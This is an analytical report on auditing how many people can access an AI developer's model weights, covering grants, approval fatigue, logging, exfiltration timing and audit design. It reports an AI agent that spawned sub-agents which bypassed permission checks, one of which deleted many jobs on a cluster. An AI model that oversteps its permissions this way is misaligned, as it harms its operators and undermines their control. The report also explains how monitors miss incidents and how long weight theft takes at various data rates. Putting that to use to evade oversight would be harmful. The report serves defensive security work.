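Replacing back-to-back seven-day grants with eight-hour ones cuts the average number of holders from 49 to 14, but further shortening has less and less effect while some people keep standing access. The 4 standing holders account for 29 percent of the person-hours when grants last eight hours and 62 percent when grants last two. Removing their standing access would reduce person-hours by as much as cutting every eight-hour grant to under five hours, and it would inconvenience 4 people instead of 30.

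### Grant length and session length

A grant's length is how long an engineer has access, while a session's length is how long one login works before she has to prove her identity again. An eight-hour grant can contain eight one-hour sessions.

Anthropic requires hourly re-authentication for its privileged cloud accounts. This limits the length of a session, and re-authenticating isn't the same as asking a colleague for approval again. Someone who mistook the hour for the length of a grant would calculate an average of 1.25 holders at the invented developer instead of 10.

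Short sessions limit how long a thief can use a stolen login token. A token copied at a random moment in a one-hour session will work for half an hour on average. Short sessions don't stop malware on the engineer's own laptop, which can wait for her to log in again each hour until her grant ends. They also don't stop a dishonest engineer, who only has to touch her security key once an hour.

The hourly rule may also have exceptions. Anthropic's August report still listed it among ten security controls, but according to ai.rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which.

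### What a wait for approval does

Approval time does not change who is eligible for access. A delay protects the weights only if someone examines the request during it. If a request sits unopened for two hours and the approver then clicks "approve", a dishonest engineer who can wait two hours still gets access.

The wait for approval can help against a hijacked account if the system also notifies the engineer whose name is on the request. She may notice that she never made the request and call the security team. This fails if the thief also controls the account or device where she gets the notification.

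A very short latency is ambiguous. Suppose approvers at the invented developer decide in 40 seconds on average. The company may have an approver on duty at all hours who knows which faults are open and can check a request against them quickly. Or the approvers may be clicking a button on their phones without reading. Two other records help to tell these apart:

- *The refusal rate.* The developer gets about 2,700 requests a quarter. If approvers refused or questioned 80 of them, somebody is reading. If they refused none, that is a reason to look further, though it isn't proof of carelessness, because nearly all requests are honest and the software may have already rejected those from ineligible people.
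- *The reasons.* "Replacing the damaged copy described in ticket 4417" is something an approver can check. "Debugging" isn't, and an approver who accepts it two hundred times can't have been checking much.

It is also useful to record when the approver opened the request, because only the time spent reading it helps protect the weights. A two-hour approval time could include five minutes of careful reading or one second, with the rest spent in a queue.

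Long waits can make access less safe by encouraging engineers to request longer grants. If engineers make 30 requests a day, seven days a week, and wait two hours for each, they spend 420 hours a week waiting. They can do other work in the meantime, but not the work that needs the weights. If the 45 regular users switch to seven-day grants, they make 45 requests a week and wait 90 hours. This saves 330 hours a week but raises the average number of people with access from 14 to 49.

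An engineer who can't get a longer grant may use the emergency route instead, as staff did in Norwegian hospitals whose normal access rules didn't fit their work. A developer that wants short grants therefore needs fast approvals, which means paying for enough approvers. If approval times rise in one quarter and grant lengths or emergency logins rise in the next, the slower approvals are the likely cause.

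### Approval fatigue

Even at a well-staffed approval desk, people can approve so many requests that they stop looking at them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. The best evidence for it comes from approvals for things other than access to model weights.

One of them is the access review, in which managers periodically check their staff's permissions and remove those that nobody needs. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study of one organization where reviewers revoked 1.2 percent of the permissions they looked at. Ten specialists interviewed for the paper estimated that about 23 percent of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. The two figures don't describe the same organization, so the exact gap means little, but the reviewers probably missed most of the permissions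 they should have revoked.

One specialist described a company that made reviewers write a note about each permission, to make them think. One reviewer typed question marks into every box. A weight-access system that requires justifications could collect equally meaningless ones, and the developer could still truthfully report that every request had a justification.

Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 102 university participants, mostly students of business computing and IT security. Each reviewed 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department. Half the permissions were excessive, and participants could work out which from a one-page description of the teams' jobs. They took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission, and revoked 44 percent of the permissions. Of those that remained, 22 percent were excessive.

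This is much better than 1.2 percent, which suggests people can do the task when they know who needs what access. Managers often don't know, and they have other work to do. The students also had plenty to find, whereas in a real system where nearly every request is legitimate, an approver can go months without seeing a bad one.

Rubber-stamped access reviews affect the headcount as well as the approval step. If the invented developer's managers confirm everyone's eligibility each quarter without checking it, engineers who left a project long ago will still be counted among the 120.

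The other evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can ask its user to approve a command before running it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said its own employees' review of these commands seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant. The company thought people probably become less careful because almost none of the commands are malicious. This is only an analogy for weight access, since an employee may see dozens of command prompts in a day, while an approver at the invented developer might see five requests, all from colleagues she knows.

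Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate alone proves little. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a prompt showing a clearly dangerous command replaced the prompt for an ordinary one.

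Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell with repetition, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue isn't the whole explanation, because most testers missed the command even when they were fresh. They were also working in a test environment, where none of their own systems were at risk. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check.

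People who approve access to weights may do better than this. If they stopped only 13.6 percent of dishonest requests, and each person had Nevo's illustrative 2 percent chance of leaking the weights without approval, an approval step would lower the chance of at least one leak among the 126 people from about 92 percent to about 89 percent. The earlier example, with the same headcount, gave 30 percent because it assumed that approval made a leak ten times less likely for each eligible engineer.

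People seem to pay more attention when a request gives them something to judge. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Many of those rejected plans were probably turned down over software design rather than safety. Still, a request that explains what the engineer will do, to which files and for how long gives the approver more to disagree with than one that shows only the engineer's name.

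The same data show that many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The nearest equivalents to these options in a weight store are long grants and emergency logins.

Software can take over some of the checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it would have allowed. For weight access, software could check whether the engineer is on call and whether the ticket she cites exists, so the approver would have fewer and more unusual cases to review. But if the software decides alone, the engineers it lets in belong in the smaller headcount, as with any automatic approval.

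The developer could also test its approvers, as Anthropic tested its testers, by occasionally sending them a harmless request with a bad reason. The share of these test requests they refuse would be better evidence of how carefully they review requests than either approval time or the ordinary refusal rate.

### What a log adds

A log can lower the risk that each person poses, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who can get in. Suppose everyone at the invented developer knows about the log, and it halves the chance that each of the 126 people who can get in will leak the weights, from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of at least one leak would fall from 92 percent to 72 percent. The halving is an invented figure, and a log that nobody reads might achieve much less.

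The first benefit is a record of who made each access. Without one, the company may notice damage but be unable to find out what happened. In a case that ai.rud.is takes from Anthropic's August report, an employee whose use of AI wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record.

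An unlogged theft of weights might never be discovered, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas somebody notices when jobs are deleted.

The second benefit is a chance to detect misuse, which depends on someone reading the log or software raising an alarm. In February, Anthropic's automated supervisor for Claude Code was flagging about 10,000 cases a week. Further software filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Filtering on that scale can lose important cases. Anthropic disclosed in April that its monitoring had flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many cluster jobs, but a later filtering stage removed them before a person saw them.

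A weight store's log should be easier to review, because the invented developer issues about 210 grants a week and one person could read every request. Each grant may involve thousands of file operations, but software can compare these with the stated reason and the approved files.

Temporary grants let a company check each read of the weights against a grant. If 124 people have standing access, any of them is allowed to open the weights at 3 a.m. If nobody has standing access, any read without a matching grant is immediately suspicious. Anthropic lists having less to monitor as one of the benefits of two-party control. The cut in person-hours therefore matters more at a company that monitors its log.

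Slow theft is harder to find because each day's activity can look normal. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several attacks through customers' compromised accounts or keys, but only by looking across many requests over time. A weight store needs the same kind of search, with a running total of each person's transfers over weeks as well as an alarm for large ones.

The third benefit is deterrence. As with reviews of emergency access, it is strongest for people who want to keep their jobs, such as curious or careless employees. A thief using someone else's account has little to fear, because the log shows the account owner's name.

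Monitoring of this kind is still partly a plan at Anthropic. As of October 2026, its safety roadmap set a target of January 1, 2027 for keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development activities and using AI to analyze them for concerning behavior by human and AI insiders.

### Copying time and detection time

Like the alarm on an emergency account, a log prevents a theft only if the company cuts the connection before the copy is complete. The time available is easy to calculate:

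copying time = size of the file ÷ permitted outbound rate

The permitted outbound rate is the most data per second that can leave the network where the weights are stored. The table uses a 2-terabyte file and round, invented rates. It compares three kinds of monitoring: an alarm that leads someone to cut the connection within an hour, a daily review that takes up to 24 hours, and a weekly review that takes up to seven days.

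| Outbound rate | Time to copy the file | Alarm (1 hour) | Daily review | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 megabytes a second | 67 minutes | Barely in time | Too late | Too late |
| 50 megabytes a second | 11 hours | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 5 megabytes a second | 4.6 days | In time | In time | Too late |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | In time | In time | In time |

A developer can better protect the weights by slowing the network or reading the log sooner. Reviewing the log weekly is nearly useless against theft unless the network is very slow.

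Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic with its ASL-3 protections in 2025 and called the first version preliminary. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. The February 2026 report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte" and claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Neither report gives a rate, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Anthropic.

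At 5 megabytes a second, an engineer with an eight-hour grant can copy 144 gigabytes, or about 7 percent of the file. She would need 14 such grants to get all of it, each with a reason and an approver. With a single seven-day grant, she could finish in under five days. At 500 megabytes a second, she could copy the file seven times in one eight-hour grant. Short grants help against a dishonest insider mainly where the network is slow, so it is best to report grant length and network speed limits together.

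The calculation is optimistic in several ways. An engineer who can run code on the weights could shrink the file to a fraction of its size by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality. She could carry a copy out on a drive if the building and the machines allow it. Two people could share the work if the limit applies to each person instead of the whole system. The limit also can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, so a patient thief may be able to hide the theft in that traffic.

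Detection time also runs from the start of the theft, not from when the company learns of it. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw to get a key to some of its models, including Mythos Preview. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two weeks. The contractors used the models but never reached the weights. If they had been stealing weights at 5 megabytes a second, they could have made three complete copies in two weeks, and a 90-minute response would have come too late to stop them.

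After any incident, people will ask whether it was the only one. In a letter to Anthropic about a different set of security incidents, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked whether the company could affirm that the three it had found were the only ones, and what period its review of 141,006 runs had covered. A developer can answer such questions about its weights only if its log covers every route to them and goes back far enough. If the developer deletes entries after 30 days, it can't find the beginning of a theft that took three months.

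### Who must be unable to alter the log

Nobody whose actions are in the log should be able to change it. At the invented developer, this rule covers at least 130 people, including the 126 who could get in and the 4 other policy administrators. It also covers approvers, people who can reset logins, anyone who runs the storage system or the access system, software accounts and AI agents. Anthropic wrote in April that logs from its models' training allow later investigations "absent tampering", and the same condition applies to a log of what people do.

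Besides deleting an entry, someone could tamper with logging by stopping the program that sends entries to the log, turning off an alarm, exempting her own account or shortening how long the company keeps records. The protection has to cover all of these.

Exemptions are especially risky because one setting may do more than anyone intended. According to ai.rud.is, traffic from the vendors that supply Anthropic with human feedback ran without the filters that block dangerous biology from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. A break-glass route could have the same fault if it bypasses the access system and that system keeps the log. The weight store should therefore keep its own log, and an unexpected gap in either log should raise an alarm.

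Companies usually send log entries straight to a separate system where accounts can add records but can't change or delete them for a fixed period. The few people who administer that system should have no access to the weights and no power to grant it, and any change they make to the logging should alert someone outside their team. If one of them is also among the 120 eligible engineers, she could take the weights and then remove the evidence. The company can easily prevent this by taking her off one of the two lists.

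## Checking and reporting the number

An outside checker can confirm a headcount only by rebuilding it from the developer's records. If the developer sends her a spreadsheet of 126 names, counting them won't show whether anyone is missing.

### The checking procedure

The steps below use the invented developer with 1,500 employees. It reports 4 people with standing access, 120 other eligible engineers and 2 people who can get in only through the emergency route.

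#### 1. Fix the rule and the date

Before the checker sees any records, she and the developer agree in writing on which models and copies the count covers, what kind of access qualifies, and whether to include contractors. Otherwise the developer could change these criteria once it knows the result.

The checker should choose the date herself, ideally by drawing a random day from the quarter that just ended, because the developer can't trim its eligible list for a day that has already passed.

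#### 2. Get the list, the settings and their history

The checker needs the eligible list, the policy settings and a record of every change to either. She should export these herself through a read-only account, or watch an engineer do it, because someone could edit a file before emailing it to her.

She can use the history to reconstruct the list for the date she drew and to check whether the list is complete. If the list had 120 names at the start of a quarter and the history shows seven additions and five removals, it should have 122 at the end. If it has 125, at least three people became eligible in a way the history doesn't record, perhaps through a change made directly in the cloud service.

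#### 3. Compare the list with the logs

The checker matches each read in the storage log to a grant, and each grant to a request, an approval and an eligible person. Each kind of mismatch points to a different problem:

| What the checker finds | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A read of the weights with no matching grant or standing privilege | Someone has a route around the access system, or a session outlasted its grant |
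| A grant with no request | An administrator, or someone using the access system's own account, gave the access directly |
| A grant to someone who wasn't on the eligible list | The list is incomplete, or the software lets in people whom the written policy excludes |
| An approval by someone who isn't on the approver list | The list of approvers is wrong, or somebody changed it |
| A grant longer than the policy allows | At least one person has an exception, and others may too |
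| A copy of the weights in daily use with no reads in the log | The log doesn't cover that copy |
| Several hours with no entries at all | Logging may have stopped, so nobody can tell who read the weights in those hours |

A few odd entries can change the count a lot. Suppose the storage log for the quarter lists 1,900 sessions in which somebody opened the weights. Of these, 1,840 fall within a grant and 52 belong to people with standing access, which leaves 8. Five of the 8 began during a grant and continued for up to an hour after it ended, which the cloud service's default settings can explain.

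The last three came from a software account for testing new models, under which 11 engineers can run code without approval. None of them is among the 6 people the developer counts as able to get in without approval, and 5 aren't on any of its lists. The smaller headcount therefore rises from 6 to 17, and the larger one from 126 to 131.

#### 4. Test a request from someone who isn't eligible

A volunteer from a department such as finance requests access to the weights and gives a plausible reason. Only she, the checker and one or two senior security staff know about the test. She asks for a grant that starts the following week, so that they have time to cancel it if an approver says yes.

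If the software rejects the volunteer's request, the setting works for people in her position. If the request reaches an approver who refuses it, only the approver's judgment is keeping her out, and the software might let most of the company send requests to an approver. If the approver grants the request, the headcount is too low, probably by many more people than just the volunteer.

Volunteers chosen to test a particular setting, such as a contractor or an engineer who left an eligible team last month, are better than volunteers chosen at random. The invented developer has 1,374 employees outside the 126. If 20 of them could in fact get a grant, a test of 30 random employees would miss all 20 about 64 percent of the time.

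#### 5. Read a sample of approvals

The developer gets about 2,700 requests a quarter, too many for an outsider to examine closely. If 5 percent of the approvals lacked a good reason, a random sample of 60 approvals would include at least one of these about 95 percent of the time. But if only three approvals in the quarter were dishonest, the same sample would have less than a 7 percent chance of including any of them.

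The checker should therefore also pick out the approvals most likely to be bad: those given within seconds, those for the longest grants, those followed by the largest transfers, and those between two people who regularly approve each other. For each one, she reads the reason, checks that the ticket existed before the request, and compares the files the engineer opened with the files the ticket was about.

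#### 6. Examine every emergency use

For each emergency login, the checker finds out who used the account, what they opened, whether the alarm reached anybody and whether someone outside the team reviewed it. She should count uses from the login records rather than from people's memories, which proved unreliable in the Australian survey of clinics and pharmacies.

The hypothetical developer recorded no use of break-glass access last quarter. The checker should ask for a drill, because the alarm for such use could be broken.

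### How an accurate number can mislead

A number can pass all six checks and still give readers the wrong idea.

The simplest way to make the number look low is to count just after removing people from the eligible list. Suppose the developer takes 50 engineers off the list on September 28, reports 76 people on September 30, and puts the 50 back during October. The 76 is accurate, but the number was 126 for most of the quarter. Publishing the quarter's maximum next to the figure for the reporting date would show the difference.

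A maximum can mislead too. If two groups of 60 engineers are eligible in alternate weeks, no more than 60 are eligible on any day, but 120 people have had a chance to request the weights. The developer should also report how many different people were eligible at any time in the quarter.

A developer could also remove people's eligibility before an audit and restore it afterwards. If audits happen every six months, the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice, and the developer knows the dates, it needs a short list on only two days a year. Unannounced audits make this much harder. The checker can also check the change history two or three months later for people who left the list before her visit and came back after it. A simple rule is to count anyone who regains eligibility within 90 days as never having lost it.

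A developer might remove people's access in good faith before an audit, discover that they can't do their jobs without it, and restore it. The number would mislead readers as much as if the developer had planned this.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. A headcount in such a report would cover only that date, which the company would know in advance. But the policy requires each report to discuss noteworthy cases in which the company's protections changed since the last report, even temporarily. If Anthropic applied that rule to eligibility, it would have to disclose a large temporary cut in the number of eligible people.

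A count can also be too low because it covers only one copy of the weights. At the invented developer, 45 of the 126 people can reach the weights only through the research role. If the research team works on its own copy, a count limited to the copy that serves customers would be 81. The checker should therefore search for other copies herself, looking for files that match the known weights, servers that run the model and very large transfers between systems. A search for matching files alone would miss a compressed copy.

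The count may also leave out the model most valuable to a thief. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which the company has no plans to release. A developer with such a model could publish an accurate headcount for its best public model and omit the more capable internal one. The developer should name the models its count covers or say that it covers all of them.

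A count of employees leaves out contractors and the staff of cloud providers. If the developer can't count a partner's staff, it should say that they aren't in the total.

### An exemption that switched off its own record

The checking procedure depends on logs, but an exemption from a control can also turn off its log. At Anthropic, one setting turned off both the biology filters and the record of their flags for eleven months. The setting did not involve access to weights, but it shows how large such a gap can become.

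According to The Next Web, Anthropic had intended the setting only for internal use. About 50,000 people used the affected feedback platforms to converse with the models and rate the answers, producing around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had supplied these people and vetted them, often poorly, and Anthropic had not vetted them itself.

Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw conversations. It ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but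 that it made other, similar problems more likely.

Everyone who can use a backup account that is exempt from approval has standing access to the weights. If the exemption also stops the logging, these people would be missing from the count, because a checker would find no mismatch in the log.

Several precautions would help:

- *A separate list of exemptions.* Each entry gives the account, the reason, the person responsible and an expiry date. The list should be outside the system that the exemptions apply to.
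- *A test of each exemption.* The checker asks someone to open a harmless file from each exempt account and sees whether the storage log records it.
- *An alarm for silence.* Anthropic's feedback platforms handled about 12 million exchanges a month, including many deliberate attempts to get harmful answers. A complete absence of flags should have looked strange.

The February risk report also missed the gap, because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A checker who assumed the developer's list of systems was complete would have missed it too. She should compare the list with a record compiled for another purpose, such as the cloud provider's bills.

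After finding the gap, Anthropic corrected its February risk assessment from very low to low. A developer that discovers a forgotten route to its weights should correct its old headcounts in the same way, or the new figure will look like a sudden rise in access.

### What present audits cover

Many technology companies cite a SOC 2 Type II report as evidence of good security. SOC 2 is a standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers whether a company had suitable controls on a particular date. For a Type II report, an accounting firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

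The company describes the system and its controls, such as "a colleague approves every request for access to production". The auditor obtains the list of grants for the period, picks perhaps 25 and checks that each has a record of approval. The auditor's report describes the tests, their results and any exceptions.

This is evidence that the approval step exists and that people don't often skip it, but it doesn't normally give a headcount. An auditor can find all 25 approvals in order whether 20 engineers are eligible or 2,000. The report may also cover only the service that customers use, and not the research clusters that hold unfinished models.

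A developer could have its headcount audited by including a limit in its SOC 2 controls. If the control were "no more than 130 people are eligible for access to model weights at any time", the auditor could test whether the developer met it throughout the audit period. SOC 2 doesn't require such a control, and companies usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

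Anthropic also listed audits among its ASL-3 security measures in 2025, and its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to having a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. The policy says this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk report on time without checking who can reach the weights.

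#### What outside reviewers see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed parts of several Anthropic reports. Its access has varied a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

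Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a related study, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

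These reviews were about AI misbehavior and the automation of research. By early November, METR had published no review of the report's appendix on weight security. Its closest work was a pair of three-week tests of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, but neither counted the people with access to the weights. Similar tests of a weight store's logs would be valuable.

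Reviewers also judge redactions. For a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions on four criteria. The current policy asks external reviewers to consider how much the company redacted, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it gave fair weight to the public interest, and whether the redacted material matters to any disagreement.

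Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one. The trust hadn't requested a review of the August report when Anthropic published it. The blogger thezvi (2026) thought in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust should at least request one next time.

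ai.rud.is noted that the caveats on six of the August report's ten weight-security controls are redacted. A reader can't tell whether two-party approval is one of the six. If it is, and its caveat exempts a team from needing a second person, everyone on that team would belong in the count of people who can get in without approval.

A headcount could partly make up for the redaction. Readers could learn the size of the exception from a statement such as "Nine people are exempt from two-party approval", which doesn't reveal to an attacker how the exception works.

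#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has started to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. In October, Anthropic began to give such access to a team from METR. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto their findings.

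An embedded evaluator could check a headcount much better than a visitor could. She could pick a random date to check each month, look at the change history without warning, and ask an engineer about a strange log entry the same afternoon. If her employee-like access lets her request access to the weights, she should also be counted.

It is less clear what she could publish. Under the terms of METR's November reviews, Anthropic could have redacted an unpublished headcount as non-public information. METR could have told readers about the redaction but not the number.

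Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Funding is also a problem. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal on evaluators' access, funding and independence by December 15, 2026.

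### What to publish and what to keep confidential

The argument for secrecy is that attackers could learn something about the target from a headcount. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share all its safety information publicly, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It redacts its public safety roadmap partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections.

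This seems a weak reason to withhold the totals. An attacker who reads that four people have standing access doesn't learn who they are, and can already guess at likely engineers from their public job profiles. Dishonest employees may know the number anyway, because Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to all its full-time staff. Very small numbers deserve more care, since reporting that one person has standing access could put that person in danger. In such cases, it would be enough to report "fewer than five".

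Other details would help an attacker much more. An attacker could use names and teams to choose targets, outbound limits to work out how long a theft would take, and a list of exemptions to decide where to start. These details should go only to the checker, along with the change history, the person-hours of access and the results of the approval tests.

Giving information to a checker also creates a risk, because she becomes a target. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. A checker can limit the risk by examining the lists on the developer's machines and taking away only totals.

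Keeping everything confidential would be safest against outside attackers, but the public would then have to trust a checker whom the developer may be paying, and nobody could compare years or companies. Publishing the number weakens the incentive to report honestly, because a developer that reports 126 people eligible for access looks worse than a rival that reports only that nobody has standing access. Stating the counting rule next to the number makes this difference easier to see.

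On balance, it seems best to publish the totals and the rule, and to give the details to the checker. The invented developer's public statement might read:

> At noon on August 19, 2026, 126 people could get access to the company's model weights under the policy in force. Four had standing access, 120 were eligible for temporary access with a colleague's approval each time, and five could use the emergency route, including three of the standing holders. Six of the 126 could get in without approval. Four other people could change the policy. From July to September, 49 people held standing or temporary access at some point, and the same 126 people could get access throughout the quarter. A typical grant lasts eight hours. The count covers employees and contractors, but not cloud providers' staff, and includes every copy of every model, released or not. A person is eligible if, in their present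 job, they could make a plausible request that the access system would let an approver grant. After the quarter ended, an outside checker chose the date for the count and compared the count with the change history and the access and storage logs.
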